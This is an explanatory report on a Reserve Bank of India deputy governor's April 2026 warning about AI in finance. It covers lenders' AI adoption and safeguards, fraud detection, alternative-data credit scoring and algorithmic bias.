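# The Reserve Bank of India deputy governor's April 2026 warning about AI in finance

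## What did the deputy governor say, and what weight does the speech carry?

On 11 April 2026, Swaminathan J, a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), gave a public lecture on artificial intelligence in finance at SASTRA University in Thanjavur, Tamil Nadu. The RBI is India's central bank and also regulates and supervises the country's banks and many of its other lenders. Newspapers reported the lecture two days later, mostly as a warning. Swaminathan said that if institutions adopt AI without proper safeguards, it can make existing weaknesses worse and also cause "entirely new forms of harm". He named five concerns: bias, opacity, misuse of data, model and concentration risk, and cyber risk. He also said that humans and institutions must remain accountable for decisions.

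The lecture, "AI in finance – what can change, what must never change", belongs to a series in memory of V Narayanan, a former head of City Union Bank. Swaminathan (2026) told the students, academics and bankers present that he would speak as a practitioner and leave the technical explanation to the university. He cited no statistics on AI, no incident and no study, and the only footnote in the published text refers to one of his earlier speeches. The lecture offers the judgement of an experienced official, and the evidence for or against it has to come from elsewhere.

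### Lenders and models

A *regulated entity* is any institution that the RBI regulates. These include commercial and co-operative banks, credit bureaus (firms that keep records of people's borrowing and repayment) and *non-banking financial companies* (NBFCs), which lend or provide other finance without a banking licence. Other Indian regulators oversee stock markets and insurers. NBFCs matter here because they lend heavily to small businesses and households and adopted automated lending early. In *Embracing meaningful assurance for sustainable growth of the NBFC Sector*, Swaminathan (2024) said that their credit rose from about a sixth of the size of bank credit in 2013 to a quarter by March 2023.

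A *model* here is a system that turns data and assumptions into an output that a business uses to make a decision. A credit model might use an applicant's income, debts and repayment record to estimate how likely the applicant is to default. The lender then approves applicants whose estimate falls below a cut-off. In a rule-based model, a person writes the rules, such as refusing a loan to anyone who missed two payments in the past year, and anyone with access can read them.

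In *machine learning*, the developer instead gives a program the records of past borrowers, including who repaid, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions fit those records. Nobody writes the resulting rule, which may combine hundreds of data items in ways that are hard to put into words. *Balancing Innovation and Prudence*, a speech M Rajeshwar Rao (2025) gave as an RBI deputy governor, similarly contrasts models that have clear rules and stated assumptions with AI models whose dense algorithms change with the data. *Generative AI* is a branch of machine learning that produces new text, images, sound or computer code. A bank may use it to run a chatbot, and a fraudster may use it to imitate a customer's voice.

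### The benefits and the five concerns

Swaminathan began with the benefits of AI. He said formal finance in India can be overwhelming, document-heavy, tied to particular languages and physically distant. Multilingual chatbots and voice interfaces could serve customers who are uneasy with paperwork or English, answer routine questions faster and track complaints better.

Credit was the benefit Swaminathan linked most directly to inclusion. Lenders have traditionally looked at collateral, financial statements and standard templates. A *thin-file borrower*, a person or firm with little or no formal credit history, has little of this to show. AI could also use evidence from transactions, repayments and business activity to find people who would repay but whom lenders now turn away. The group is large. Rao put the share of Indian adults with formal access to institutional credit at only about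 25 per cent. Swaminathan said the new methods would supplement the old ones, which "remain important and will continue to matter".

He also expected AI to flag suspicious payments early enough for someone to intervene, and to help the RBI's own supervisors. They have relied on periodic returns, which describe the past. Software that searches large volumes of data for anomalies could give them earlier warning.

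Swaminathan then turned to his concerns, starting with bias. Data on past lending reflect past inequality and exclusion, and a model trained on such data can reproduce those patterns more efficiently and at larger scale. In credit, he said, the outcomes may be difficult to justify and also harder to detect, because a numerical score looks objective. He treated bias as a consumer protection issue as much as an engineering one.

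He was most concrete about opacity. A lender may receive an output that neither the customer, the manager nor the regulator can understand. He said the institution must still be able to explain itself when it refuses someone credit, freezes an account, wrongly flags a transaction or pushes an unsuitable product. He added that "the machine decided" is no defence of a decision that materially affects a person's economic life.

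He spoke briefly about data. He said that financial data is among the most sensitive kinds of personal information and that AI systems need a great deal of it. Institutions therefore have to think about consent, storage, sharing, access and purpose limitation (using data only for the purpose they collected it for).

The next passage, headed "Model risk" in the published text, contains two separate arguments. The first is about scale within a single institution. A poor judgement in one branch once affected a limited number of accounts, whereas a flawed model can affect decisions about millions of customers. The second is about concentration, the dependence of many institutions on the same model, dataset or supplier, which Swaminathan said can turn individual vulnerabilities into "correlated vulnerabilities". If ten lenders use models with different flaws, a borrower wrongly refused by one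 may succeed at another. If all ten use the same flawed model, they will refuse the same borrower and also make the same bad lending decisions.

The last risk on the list was cyber risk. AI can strengthen a bank's defences, but attackers can also use it to write more convincing phishing messages, make deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images of real people), probe systems for weak points and automate the whole attack.

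Most of Swaminathan's five concerns are old problems in finance that AI could make larger. Lenders discriminated, clerks misused customer files and swindlers impersonated people long before machine learning. The harms in the lecture that come closest to "entirely new" are a refusal that nobody inside the bank can explain and an identical error at many lenders at once, though both have precedents. Swaminathan himself did not sort his concerns into old and new.

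### The principles and the three tests

He then offered five principles, led by human responsibility. He said AI "may support decision-making", but a bank or NBFC cannot hand its responsibility to an algorithm, a vendor or a platform. His phrase "humans and institutions" could mean the loan officer, the head of risk, the board or the company as a legal person, and Swaminathan did not say who should answer for what. He also did not ask that a person approve each decision.

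On fairness and explainability, which he wanted institutions to build in from the start, he was more exact. He distinguished explanations by audience:

- A customer should get a clear and understandable reason for an important decision.
- Management should know how the model behaves, what it assumes and where its limits lie.
- Supervisors should have grounds for confidence that the system is robust, auditable and well governed.

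Under this scheme, a lender could use a complicated model, provided that each audience gets an explanation that fits its needs. The deputy governor did not address the technical question of whether such a model can yield a true and useful reason for the customer.

The principle on data governance covered data from collection to deletion, including the basis on which an institution uses it, how long it keeps it and who can see it. Under the principle on institutional capacity, boards need to understand enough to ask the right questions, and risk managers need to know what to check independently of the people who built the model. He said the RBI's own supervisors must learn too. The remaining principle was inclusion, which he wanted to be a design objective rather than an accidental by-product. In his view, having many users is not enough, and the harder question is who remains excluded because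 of geography, language, literacy, age or income.

From this he drew three tests for AI in Indian finance: whether it advances inclusion, improves efficiency and strengthens trust. A system that does all three serves a public purpose, and sophistication does not make up for falling short. He did not say how to measure the three or which matters most, although they can conflict. Suppose a lender's new model approves more first-time borrowers at lower cost, but the lender cannot tell rejected applicants why they were refused. The lender does well on inclusion and efficiency but poorly on trust. Read literally, the lecture requires a pass on all three, so this lender would fail.

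### A warning with a condition

Swaminathan spent nearly as much of the lecture on AI's benefits as on the concerns, and between the two he stated his position: "We should neither be taken in by technological hype nor retreat into being defensive." He made the same point by describing Narayanan as a banker who adopted technology earlier than many of his peers and also kept up personal lending relationships with small and medium firms.

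A reader of the headlines could easily have missed this. Three reports of the speech had headlines that were accurate but covered only part of it. Business Standard's *AI without safeguards can amplify weaknesses in finance sector*, a syndicated report of 13 April, led with the warning, then covered the benefits and the call for balance. It also shortened the fourth concern to "model risk", leaving out concentration. Anupreksha Jain's *RBI's Swaminathan flags AI risks in finance, warns against opaque systems*, published in the same newspaper that day, opened with all five concerns and came to the benefits later. A third item on the newspaper's site, *AI can help improve credit delivery and contribute meaningfully to fraud detection*, was mostly about the benefits and listed none of the five concerns.

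The "if" in the central sentence matters more than the choice of headline, because Swaminathan warned against adopting AI without safeguards. He did not say that Indian lenders lack safeguards, or how many do, and he did not ask anyone to stop using AI.

### The speaker's office

Swaminathan Janakiraman came to the central bank from commercial banking. According to the Reserve Bank of India (2023), he had spent more than 34 years at State Bank of India, the country's largest bank, and was its managing director for corporate banking and subsidiaries when the government appointed him. He took office on 26 June 2023 for three years, and the government has since extended his term by two years from 26 June 2026 (The Free Press Journal, *RBI extends deputy governor Swaminathan Janakiraman's term by two years*).

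The RBI has a governor and four deputy governors, who divide its departments among them. The RBI's *Portfolios of Deputy Governors* (2026), in force since 4 May, assigns Swaminathan supervision, consumer education and protection, financial inclusion, deposit insurance and the legal department, among others. As the most senior deputy, he also coordinates the work of the four. At the time of the lecture, he already ran supervision, consumer protection and inclusion under the RBI's October 2025 allocation, but T Rabi Sankar was then the senior deputy.

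The deputy governor who gave the April warning oversaw supervision, while Shirish Chandra Murmu holds regulation and enforcement, and Rohit Jain has had the fintech department since May. The regulation department writes the rules. The supervision department sends examiners into banks and NBFCs to see whether they follow the rules and are sound. The speaker therefore could not issue a rule on AI on his own authority, but he oversaw the people who would question a bank about its models. His other departments closely match the lecture's emphasis on customers' right to be given reasons and on people at the margins of formal finance.

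### Speeches, guidance and Directions

A speech by an RBI official is not binding, so the RBI cannot fine a lender for failing to follow it.

The RBI sets binding rules by issuing directions. The Banking Regulation Act of 1949 gives it this power over banks, and the Reserve Bank of India Act of 1934 gives it a similar power over NBFCs. A "Master Direction" gathers the rules on one subject into one document. A firm that breaches a direction can be fined or have its business restricted. New rules also go through a slower process than a speech, usually with a draft and a period for comment. The RBI reports that it set up a Regulatory Review Cell on 1 October 2025 to review each regulation periodically, taking the industry's comments into account.

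Guidance lies between the two. It sets out the RBI's principles and what the RBI expects institutions to do about them, generally with more freedom in how they do it than a detailed rule would allow. How firmly a document labelled guidance binds depends on its wording and the legal power the RBI invokes. In any case, examiners can ask how an institution has met the guidance and treat a gap as a weakness in its management.

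Swaminathan's 2024 speech to NBFCs includes an example of how supervision makes rules effective. The Master Directions let an NBFC's board set its interest rates but describe rates beyond a certain level as excessive. Examiners who visited lenders found that many charged interest from the day they approved a loan rather than the day they paid it out, and that some charged a full month's interest on loans outstanding for only part of the month. The RBI told those lenders to refund the excess.

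Swaminathan announced no rule, deadline or penalty in the April lecture. He did not mention the FREE-AI report, which an RBI-appointed committee on responsible AI had published in August 2025, or the model risk guidance that the RBI was then preparing and issued in final form on 3 December 2026. The speech carried practical weight because he was in charge of supervision, and a prudent bank expects its examiners to ask about the things that official worries about. Swaminathan (2026), in *Issues and challenges in banking supervision in the digital era*, had already advised institutions in January to prepare for more intensive questions on model risk, explainability and fairness.

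### What was new in April

Very little of the diagnosis was new. In May 2024 Swaminathan had urged NBFCs not to rely blindly on rule-based credit engines, which are only as good as their data and criteria, and to have the models validated regularly. Rao's speech of September 2025 had already covered all five concerns, along with copyright and the danger that similar trading models would move markets together. He asked lenders to keep a human in the loop, so that AI supports human decisions rather than replacing them, and called for "optimistic vigilance". The following month Sankar (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, said that AI can inform decisions "but it cannot own them", and proposed judging each application by inclusion, resilience and efficiency. Swaminathan's three tests replace resilience with trust, which was the first of Sankar's closing "guideposts".

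Swaminathan had also made some of these points before. In October 2025 he spoke of risks from algorithmic decisions that can spread from single institutions to the whole system, according to Rediff's *Algorithmic Decisions Pose Systemic Risks* (2025). In his January speech he said that a regulated entity cannot outsource responsibility, and he asked more directly than in April, "who owns the outcome when a model drives a decision?" He also said in January that models can produce unfair results through proxies, a problem the April lecture did not mention. Proxies are data items, such as a postcode, that stand in for a characteristic the model does not use directly.

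Swaminathan's April speech made smaller additions. Sankar had wanted AI decisions to be explainable to regulators and consumers. Swaminathan added management and said what each of the three should receive. He also extended the duty to explain beyond loans to frozen accounts, flagged payments and mis-sold products. And he brought benefits, dangers and principles together in one short text for a lay audience. That probably contributed more to the press coverage than any single idea in the speech.

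Later speeches kept the same condition but put more emphasis on adoption. In August 2026 the RBI's governor, Sanjay Malhotra (2026), in *Winning in the AI Era*, told bankers that they must not hold back from AI, and that the RBI regards it as a capability to harness responsibly and "not merely as a risk to be contained". He asked each bank to consider how it could speed up adoption. He also listed seven risks and said banks could not answer a customer, an auditor or the RBI with "The model decided". His instructions were more practical than Swaminathan's: banks should keep an inventory of every AI system in use, including those inside vendors' products, test systems by deliberately attacking them, and make sure people can still step in and override them. Both men wanted adoption with safeguards, though a bank that had read only the April headlines might have thought the policy had changed.

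Rohit Jain, speaking on 9 September, named speed, concentration and opacity as risks. He said none of them is entirely new, but technology can spread their effects faster and more widely. The Tribune's *RBI flags speed, concentration, opacity as key risks as AI use grows* (2026) also quotes him on responsibility, saying that an institution may outsource the computation, "but it cannot outsource the consequence".

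Swaminathan returned to the subject on 15 October 2026. He said a third-party model may support a decision, but the regulated entity keeps the responsibility that comes with its licence, as The Tribune's *Banks remain responsible for risks even when services outsourced to fintechs* (2026) reports. He also said more than he had in April about how banks can lose control. *Not every friction in finance is inefficiency, says RBI DG Swaminathan* (Subrata Panda, 2026) gives his examples of useful friction: independent verification, a cooling-off period, or a "maker-checker" arrangement, in which one employee enters a transaction and another approves it. These steps take time but catch errors or fraud. When a bank replaces one with an algorithm, the risk remains, and Swaminathan wanted the bank to ask "what risk was that step controlling, and where does that control now reside?" If the bank has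 no clear answer, he said, the simplification may have weakened control. A bank can apply that question to a specific process, which it could not do with most of the April principles.

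## How much AI do Indian lenders use, and how well do they check it?

When Swaminathan spoke, the RBI already had evidence on how many Indian lenders had safeguards for AI. It ran two surveys in early 2025, and the FREE-AI committee published the results that August. About one institution in five was using or developing AI, mostly of a simple kind. Fewer than four in ten of those institutions had even the most common safeguard.

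### Who uses AI

Between February and May 2025, the RBI's supervision department gave a short questionnaire to 612 institutions that together held close to 90 per cent of the sector's assets. They included banks of all sizes, NBFCs, national development lenders and asset reconstruction companies, which buy bad loans. Around the same time, the fintech department surveyed 76 entities in more depth, including some fintech and technology companies. It then interviewed the chief technology or digital officers at 55 of them.

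Of the 612 institutions, 127 (20.8 per cent) said they were using or developing at least one AI system, so some of the 127 may have had nothing running yet. Of the 171 NBFCs surveyed, 27 per cent used AI in some way. Urban co-operative banks, which are mostly small local lenders, used it much less. In their smallest tier, mainly banks with deposits of up to ₹100 crore (₹1 billion), none reported any AI. In the next two tiers, the share was below 10 per cent. Larger public and private banks used it more.

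The 20.8 per cent figure counts institutions regardless of size, so a co-operative bank with one branch counts as much as State Bank of India. Since the institutions using AI were mostly large, the share of customers whose bank uses AI is almost certainly well above a fifth, though the RBI did not publish an estimate.

Smaller institutions held back mainly because they lacked staff and infrastructure and saw little business case. Respondents also complained of poor data, too little computing power and legal uncertainty. Some feared that whatever they bought would soon be obsolete. Most institutions other than the large banks and NBFCs wanted projects that would pay for themselves quickly.

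### What they use it for

The RBI counted 583 AI applications, including those still under development. Customer support accounted for 15.6 per cent, credit underwriting (deciding whether and on what terms to lend) for 13.7 per cent, sales and marketing for 11.8 per cent, and cybersecurity for 10.6 per cent. Most respondents relied on rule-based systems that do not learn from data, or on moderately complex machine learning. They said simpler models were easier to control, explain and fit into old computer systems.

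Two-thirds of the 76 entities in the deeper survey were exploring generative AI, but mostly through limited experiments such as chatbots for their own employees. They were reluctant to use it in financial services for customers, citing sensitive data, bias and the difficulty of explaining outputs. The opaque systems that worried Swaminathan were therefore uncommon in early 2025, partly because many lenders shared his concerns.

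This reassurance is weakest for credit. The FREE-AI committee described the most common uses as typically lower-risk, which is fair for a chatbot that answers routine questions but hard to accept for underwriting, which the committee listed elsewhere among the "high-stakes applications". The 13.7 per cent share comes to about 80 applications, but the RBI's category covers both models that score applicants for personal loans and credit cards and software that only extracts data from loan documents. The number of systems that judged borrowers was therefore smaller, and the RBI did not publish it.

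### The missing checks

The RBI also published the share of AI users that had each of several checks. The right-hand column below gives the kind of problem a lender could miss without each check.

| Check | Share of AI users | What a lender could miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining on newer data | 37% | The model still applies patterns that no longer hold |
| Validation for bias and fairness | 35% | One group gets worse results than another with the same repayment record |
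| Human in the loop | 28% | A plainly wrong output reaches a customer |
| Monitoring for drift | 21% | Accuracy declines gradually as borrowers or the economy change |
| Audit logs | 18% | Nobody can reconstruct the data and model version behind a disputed decision |
| Interpretation tools | 15% | The model relies heavily on an irrelevant or improper data item |
| Real-time performance monitoring | 14% | A sudden fault, such as a broken data feed, corrupts thousands of outputs |
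| Regular audits | 14% | Staff do not follow the controls that exist on paper |
| Bias mitigation protocols | 10% | Someone finds a bias, but nobody has the job of correcting it |

*Drift* is the decline in a model's accuracy as its input data, or the relationships within them, change. Suppose a lender trains a credit model in good years and approves applicants whose estimated chance of default is below 4 per cent. A downturn then doubles those applicants' true risk, but the model's estimates stay the same. New loans take months to go bad, so the lender may not notice until it has made many more of them. Monitoring would give an earlier warning by comparing new applicants with those in the training data, and early missed payments with the model's predictions.

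Retraining a model does not replace monitoring it for drift. Since 37 per cent of users retrained their models and only 21 per cent monitored drift, at least 16 per cent, or about 20 institutions, retrained without monitoring. If such a lender retrains once a year and conditions change a month after retraining, it could use a failing model for another eleven months.

At least a quarter of AI users tested for bias but had no protocol for dealing with it. The RBI also found that testing was limited to the development stage. A model that passes a fairness test on past customers can become less fair when the lender uses it in a new district or for a new kind of worker, and testing only before launch will not detect this.

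Only about a third of respondents, mainly large public and private banks, had some board-level framework for overseeing AI, and a quarter had formal processes for handling AI incidents or failures. The RBI did not make clear which respondents these fractions refer to, but they almost certainly don't cover all 612 institutions, because a third of those would be about 200, more than the number using AI. Most entities had no system for tracing where their data came from and how it had changed. If a credit bureau corrected faulty records, a lender without such a system would struggle to find the decisions that had relied on them.

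### How far to trust these figures

The answers are self-reported, and there is no indication that examiners checked them. An institution has little reason to understate its controls to its supervisor, so the true shares may be lower. A "yes" also doesn't show how well a control works. A lender could count as having a human in the loop even if a clerk approved hundreds of outputs an hour.

The broad definition of AI, by contrast, makes lenders' checks look weaker than they are, because some of the missing checks were unnecessary or not yet due. A lender does not need a tool such as SHAP, which estimates how much each data item contributed to an output, to interpret a model whose rules anyone can read. Nor can it monitor the live performance of a system that it is still building. The RBI did not publish a breakdown by type of use, which would help most here because keeping no logs for a marketing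 model is very different from keeping none for a credit model.

Even so, the broad definition cannot easily explain all of the results, because rule-based systems also go out of date and lenders need a record of their decisions too. Many institutions had evidently started to use AI before deciding how to check it, which is the situation Swaminathan warned about a year later. That does not mean four-fifths of AI-using lenders were running dangerous models without checks.

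### What changed in 2026

The figures are now more than a year and a half old, and no newer official statistics have replaced them. In January 2026 the government's annual Economic Survey still relied on the 21 per cent figure, according to Business Standard's *21% of surveyed banks, institutions implementing/developing AI* (2026). *Regulation, Supervision and Financial Stability* (2026), a chapter of the RBI's annual report, lists a study of AI adoption among supervised institutions in the year to March 2026 but gives no results. That study may overlap with the 612-institution survey, which ended in May 2025.

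Other evidence points to wider use, at least among large banks. In May, *Tech edge* (Kelkar, 2026) described state-owned lenders expanding AI in customer onboarding, business underwriting, fraud detection and cybersecurity. An August report by the industry body FICCI, the Indian Banks' Association and Boston Consulting Group found that the share of banks putting generative AI into practice had "risen sharply", according to The Tribune's *Indian banks shift from AI experimentation to scale* (2026), which gives no number. The barriers were much the same as in 2025: data, skills, governance concerns and uncertain returns. The report's most striking figures, such as a 50 to 90 per cent cut in loan processing times, are estimates of what banks could achieve.

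The most specific new numbers come from Zeta, which sells banking technology and so has an interest in the subject. It polled 40 senior executives at 18 large banks and NBFCs. *Indian banks bet on AI but hold back on scale* (Shinde, 2026) reports that seven in ten chief data officers said their banks used AI actively, and 30 per cent had reached deployment at scale. This does not show a rise from the RBI's 21 per cent to 70 per cent, because the RBI's sample included hundreds of small institutions and Zeta asked only large ones. If each of the 18 has one chief data officer, seven in ten is at most 13 people.

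Zeta also found that banks mostly kept AI to low-stakes tasks that someone could review, such as customer support and document handling, and used it much less for whole workflows or high-stakes decisions. Bank chiefs described similarly limited use in October, according to *Time to implement AI at scale, with clear objectives* (Varier, 2026). R Subramaniakumar, who heads RBL Bank, said adoption was still at an early stage, and Rajiv Anand of IndusInd Bank wanted banks to move beyond pilots.

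Much less is known about whether the checks have improved. Mint's *AI-led cyber threats top risk for lenders over next 12 months* reports that in April the RBI gave banks two months to produce a board-approved review of their cybersecurity gaps. It also asked them to draw up an AI governance and security framework, so the share of banks with a formal framework has probably risen. Banks sought consultants' help with the review because they lacked enough AI engineers, which suggests that the skills shortage persists.

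The RBI also surveyed 33 banks and 10 large NBFCs about cyber risk. Most rated their preparedness for AI-enabled attacks as "Developing" or "Intermediate", according to the RBI's *Macrofinancial Risks* (2026), a chapter of its June stability report. These ratings are about attackers' use of AI, so they are little evidence of how lenders check their own models. The early-2025 percentages are still the best available figures on drift monitoring, audit logs and bias testing.

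### A system in use: MuleHunter.ai

The Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, an RBI subsidiary, developed MuleHunter.ai, the best-known AI system in Indian banking. It looks for *mule accounts*, which criminals use to move stolen money. Banks traditionally searched for these accounts with fixed rules, such as flagging any account that receives a large sum and empties within hours. The Hub found that such rules were slow, wrongly flagged many legitimate accounts and still missed many mule accounts.

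MuleHunter.ai uses many features of an account's behaviour and transactions, drawn from real frauds, to estimate the probability that the account is a mule. The bank then investigates and decides what to do. According to the RBI, 26 banks were running the system by 31 March 2026, with four more to follow.

The main published result is that the tool was detecting about 20,000 mule accounts a month in November 2025, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI-Enabled Tool Mule Hunter Detecting 20,000 Mule Accounts Every Month* (2025). Nearly 20 banks had adopted it by then, so it was detecting a little over 1,000 accounts per bank each month. Governor Sanjay Malhotra said it had "a good success rate", as quoted in Rediff's *RBI Governor*, but did not state the rate. It is also unclear whether the 20,000 are accounts the tool flagged or accounts banks later confirmed as mules.

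That difference could be very large, because mules are rare. If a bank had 10 million accounts, 10,000 of them mules, a tool that caught 90 per cent of the mules and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the honest accounts would flag 9,000 mules and about 100,000 honest accounts. Even if it wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent, roughly half of the flagged accounts would belong to innocent people. Judging the tool would require knowing how many flagged accounts turned out to be honest and how many mules it missed.

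Errors of this kind may soon harm customers more. After a Supreme Court order of 4 August 2026, the RBI proposed rules for transactions of ₹1,000 or more that a bank's monitoring systems, including AI tools, flag as suspected mule activity. Panda (2026) reports in *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* that the bank would have to block the money at once and tell the customer why. The customer would have 20 days to explain, and the bank would then have 10 days to decide. If the bank wrongly rejected the explanation, the hold could last up to 60 days, or longer if the police or another authority asked for it. Banks could freeze a whole account only in exceptional circumstances.

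The same subsidiary is developing a Digital Payment Intelligence Platform, and seven banks had joined its pilot by the end of March. For now, the platform is a shared registry built from suspicious and fraudulent transactions that banks report. The RBI plans to add an AI model later that will give banks a real-time risk score for each payment. Before acting, bank staff can investigate an account that MuleHunter.ai has flagged, but they will have far less time to question a risk score while a customer is waiting to pay.

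## Does AI lending bring in excluded borrowers or shut them out?

Unlike fraud tools, which affect people who already have an account, credit models also affect people whom formal finance has left out. Swaminathan hoped that AI would bring more of them in but feared that it would repeat old exclusions. Indian evidence that AI helps include people is stronger than evidence that it excludes them, partly because researchers have studied inclusion more. New kinds of data have helped people with no credit history to borrow, and in most direct comparisons automated tools discriminated less than human lenders. But there is very little published evidence on whether the models Indian lenders now use are biased by caste, religion or region.

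### Scoring someone who has never borrowed

A thin-file borrower has no credit bureau score, or has one based on too few past loans to be reliable. *Alternative-data credit scoring* assesses these borrowers using other records. The RBI committee's FREE-AI report listed utility payments, mobile phone use, e-commerce and goods and services tax (GST) filings. According to TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans*, Governor Malhotra told banks in August 2026 that such data could open credit to people and firms that manual underwriting cannot assess, such as first-time borrowers, gig workers and small firms without formal books.

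A lender can use bank records to assess, for example, a tea seller who accepts payments through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's system for instant transfers between bank accounts by phone. With the seller's consent, the lender obtains the account history and calculates average weekly takings, how much they vary, how many days pass without a sale, and how often the balance falls close to zero. If the seller files goods and services tax returns, the lender can compare the declared turnover with the payments. A model fitted to the same measures for past borrowers then estimates the seller's risk of default.

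### Evidence that new data widens access

*Financial Inclusion and Alternate Credit Scoring for the Millennials* (Agarwal, Alok and colleagues, 2020) analysed 417,578 applications to a large Indian app-based lender between February 2016 and November 2018, of which the lender approved 272,931. Its loans ranged from ₹10,000 to ₹200,000 and lasted at most 180 days. The researchers had each applicant's salary, education, credit score (where one existed) and phone data, such as the installed apps, number of contacts and operating system. They also had call logs for many borrowers.

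They measured each model's predictive power by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The credit score alone scored only 0.59. Basic phone data scored about the same, at 0.60, and adding call logs raised the figure to 0.66. With a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, phone data reached about 0.77, against 0.58 for the credit score. Phone data also helped predict default among some 3,300 borrowers whom the lender had approved without a credit score, with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.77 depending on the technique.

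Some of the signals have little obvious connection with debt. Defaulters spread their calls over fewer people and left more calls unanswered. Other things being equal, having a banking or investment app cut the odds of default by 32 per cent, and owning an iPhone roughly halved them. If an applicant's estimated risk would otherwise be 20 per cent, a banking app lowers it to about 15 per cent, and having an iPhone too lowers it to about 8 per cent. A lender with a 10 per cent cut-off would therefore reject an applicant who had only the banking app but accept one who also had an iPhone.

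The researchers then applied their model to applicants the lender had refused. With a 10 per cent cut-off, stricter than the lender's actual default rate of 12 to 13.5 per cent, the model would have approved 42 per cent of refused applicants with a credit score and 36 per cent of those without one. The journal version, *Financial Inclusion and Alternate Credit Scoring* (2022), also concludes that lenders could reach people who have no score without increasing defaults.

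These defaults are predictions, since the lender never made the loans, and the predictions look overconfident. Among refused applicants who had a credit score, the model gave 22 per cent a default risk below 1 per cent, which is hard to believe at a lender where about one loan in eight went bad. The applicants likely to benefit were not poor. The average customer earned ₹37,524 a month, roughly three times the median income per head, and applicants had to upload a salary slip. The RBI's 2022 digital lending guidelines barred loan apps from reading call logs and contact lists, so lenders can no longer use some of the study's most informative data.

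Payment records are a more promising source, and the evidence on them covers the whole country. In *Cross-Platform Digital Payments and Customer-Driven Data Sharing*, Alok, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) used credit bureau data on all consumer loans in India to study lending after UPI launched in 2016. They compared postcodes where banks that joined UPI early already held a large share of deposits with nearby postcodes where those banks held a small share. Credit had followed similar trends in both groups before the launch. Afterwards, lending in the first group rose by an extra 15 per cent of its earlier average.

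The gains for first-time borrowers came from *fintechs*, lenders that work mainly through apps and automated processing. The number of fintech loans to people new to credit rose 83-fold in the high-exposure postcodes, from a very low base, while banks' additional lending went mostly to borrowers with good credit records. Another version of the study, *Breaking Barriers to Financial Access* (2024), says only fintechs lent to new borrowers. The researchers found no evidence that default rates rose.

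UPI is a payment system, not AI, and the national figures don't show which lenders used machine learning. But Alok and colleagues also obtained records from a fintech lender to roadside kiosks. Kiosk owners with more UPI transactions had higher internal credit scores, larger loans and lower interest rates, so this lender, at least, was using payment records. Fintech lending also grew fastest where the telecom company Reliance Jio had brought cheap mobile internet early. Someone without a bank account, a phone or affordable data has no digital payment records to score, which is one answer to Swaminathan's question about who is still left out.

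Unlike those two studies, Tantri (2021), in *Fintech for the Poor*, compares a model with the loan officers it might replace, using applications to an Indian bank. The model could lend 60 per cent more at the officers' own delinquency rate (the share of loans that fall behind on payments), or cut delinquency by a third at their approval rate. The bank's incentives made each officer more lenient at some times of the month, so Tantri could estimate how refused applicants might have repaid from the loans an officer made only at those times. The gains remained when Tantri prevented the algorithm from discriminating against disadvantaged social classes.

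### Bias without intent

A lender can make more good loans overall and still treat one group worse than another. Nobody needs to intend this.

Past lending is the most familiar cause. *Caste and Credit* (Sangwan and Saha, 2026) analysed a national household survey from 2011–12 and found that households from the general castes, which fall outside India's official categories of disadvantaged groups, were more likely to apply for bank loans and received larger ones. Lower-caste households relied more on moneylenders, who do not normally report repayments to a credit bureau. A bank that trains a model on loans from such a period will have relatively few records of lower-caste borrowers and none of the moneylender debts they repaid.

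The effect depends on what the developer trains the model to predict. A model trained to predict which applications officers approved will copy the officers' prejudices directly. It has a better chance of correcting them if it is trained to predict repayment, since a borrower from a disfavoured group who repaid counts as a success. But the repayment data cover only the people officers approved, on the terms the officers set. If officers charged one group higher interest, some of its members will have defaulted because of the interest, and the model will treat the group's characteristics as signs of risk.

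Having few records of a group is another cause. Suppose a lender has records of 50,000 salaried men in cities and 300 women who run village shops. Frequent cash withdrawals may mean that the men are in financial distress but that the women are restocking their shops. With only 300 records of the women, the program has little basis for detecting this difference and will mostly apply the rule that fits the men.

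Deleting gender or caste from the data does not prevent discrimination, because proxies remain. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) describes how lenders have left out protected characteristics to comply with discrimination law, an approach called "fairness through unawareness", while other data still carry the same information. In India, surnames, home districts and occupations all give clues to caste. The India Forum's *Algorithms Don't Need Your Surname to Guess Your Caste. That's a Problem*, which is about recruitment software, cites an experiment in which employers called back applicants with Dalit surnames about two-thirds as often as applicants with upper-caste surnames. (Dalits are the communities the caste system ranked lowest and treated as untouchable.) Software trained on such hiring records can reproduce the pattern even if a company removes the surnames.

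A proxy may also be a good predictor, which makes it harder to decide whether to use it. In the phone study, owning an iPhone predicted repayment even after the researchers accounted for salary. Owning one may reflect family wealth, which helps a borrower keep up payments in a bad month but also tends to differ by caste. Removing this information would make the model less accurate, but keeping it could penalise people for their parents' poverty.

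Sankar warned in October 2025 that even small biases in training data can systematically exclude whole groups. Small errors matter because lenders use cut-offs. If a model overstates a group's risk by one percentage point, a lender with a 10 per cent cut-off will wrongly reject members whose true risk is between 9 and 10 per cent.

The lender is unlikely to notice that its model is refusing people who would have repaid, because it has no repayment records for anyone it refused. It then trains the next version of the model on the same incomplete records. Human loan officers have this problem too, but they make different mistakes, so some will lend to people others would have refused, and those loans show whether such people repay. If many lenders use the same model, a rival's records won't reveal the mistake either, because the rival will have refused the same kinds of people.

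### What the default figures hide

In this invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. In each group, 800 would repay and 200 would default, so the groups are equally creditworthy. One model assesses all the applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants approved | 720 of 800 | 560 of 800 |
| Bad applicants approved | 60 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Good applicants wrongly refused | 80 (10%) | 240 (30%) |
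| Defaults among approved loans | 60 of 780 (7.7%) | 40 of 600 (6.7%) |

An applicant who would repay is three times as likely to be refused if they are from group B rather than group A. The lender cannot see this in its default figures, because group B borrowers default slightly less often. It refused 400 people in group B and cannot tell which 240 of them would have repaid.

The model falls well short of one common measure of fairness and nearly meets another. *Equal opportunity* requires it to approve the same share of good applicants in each group, but it approves 90 per cent in group A and 70 per cent in group B. *Predictive parity* requires approved borrowers in each group to default at the same rate, and the rates are close, at 7.7 per cent in group A and 6.7 per cent in group B.

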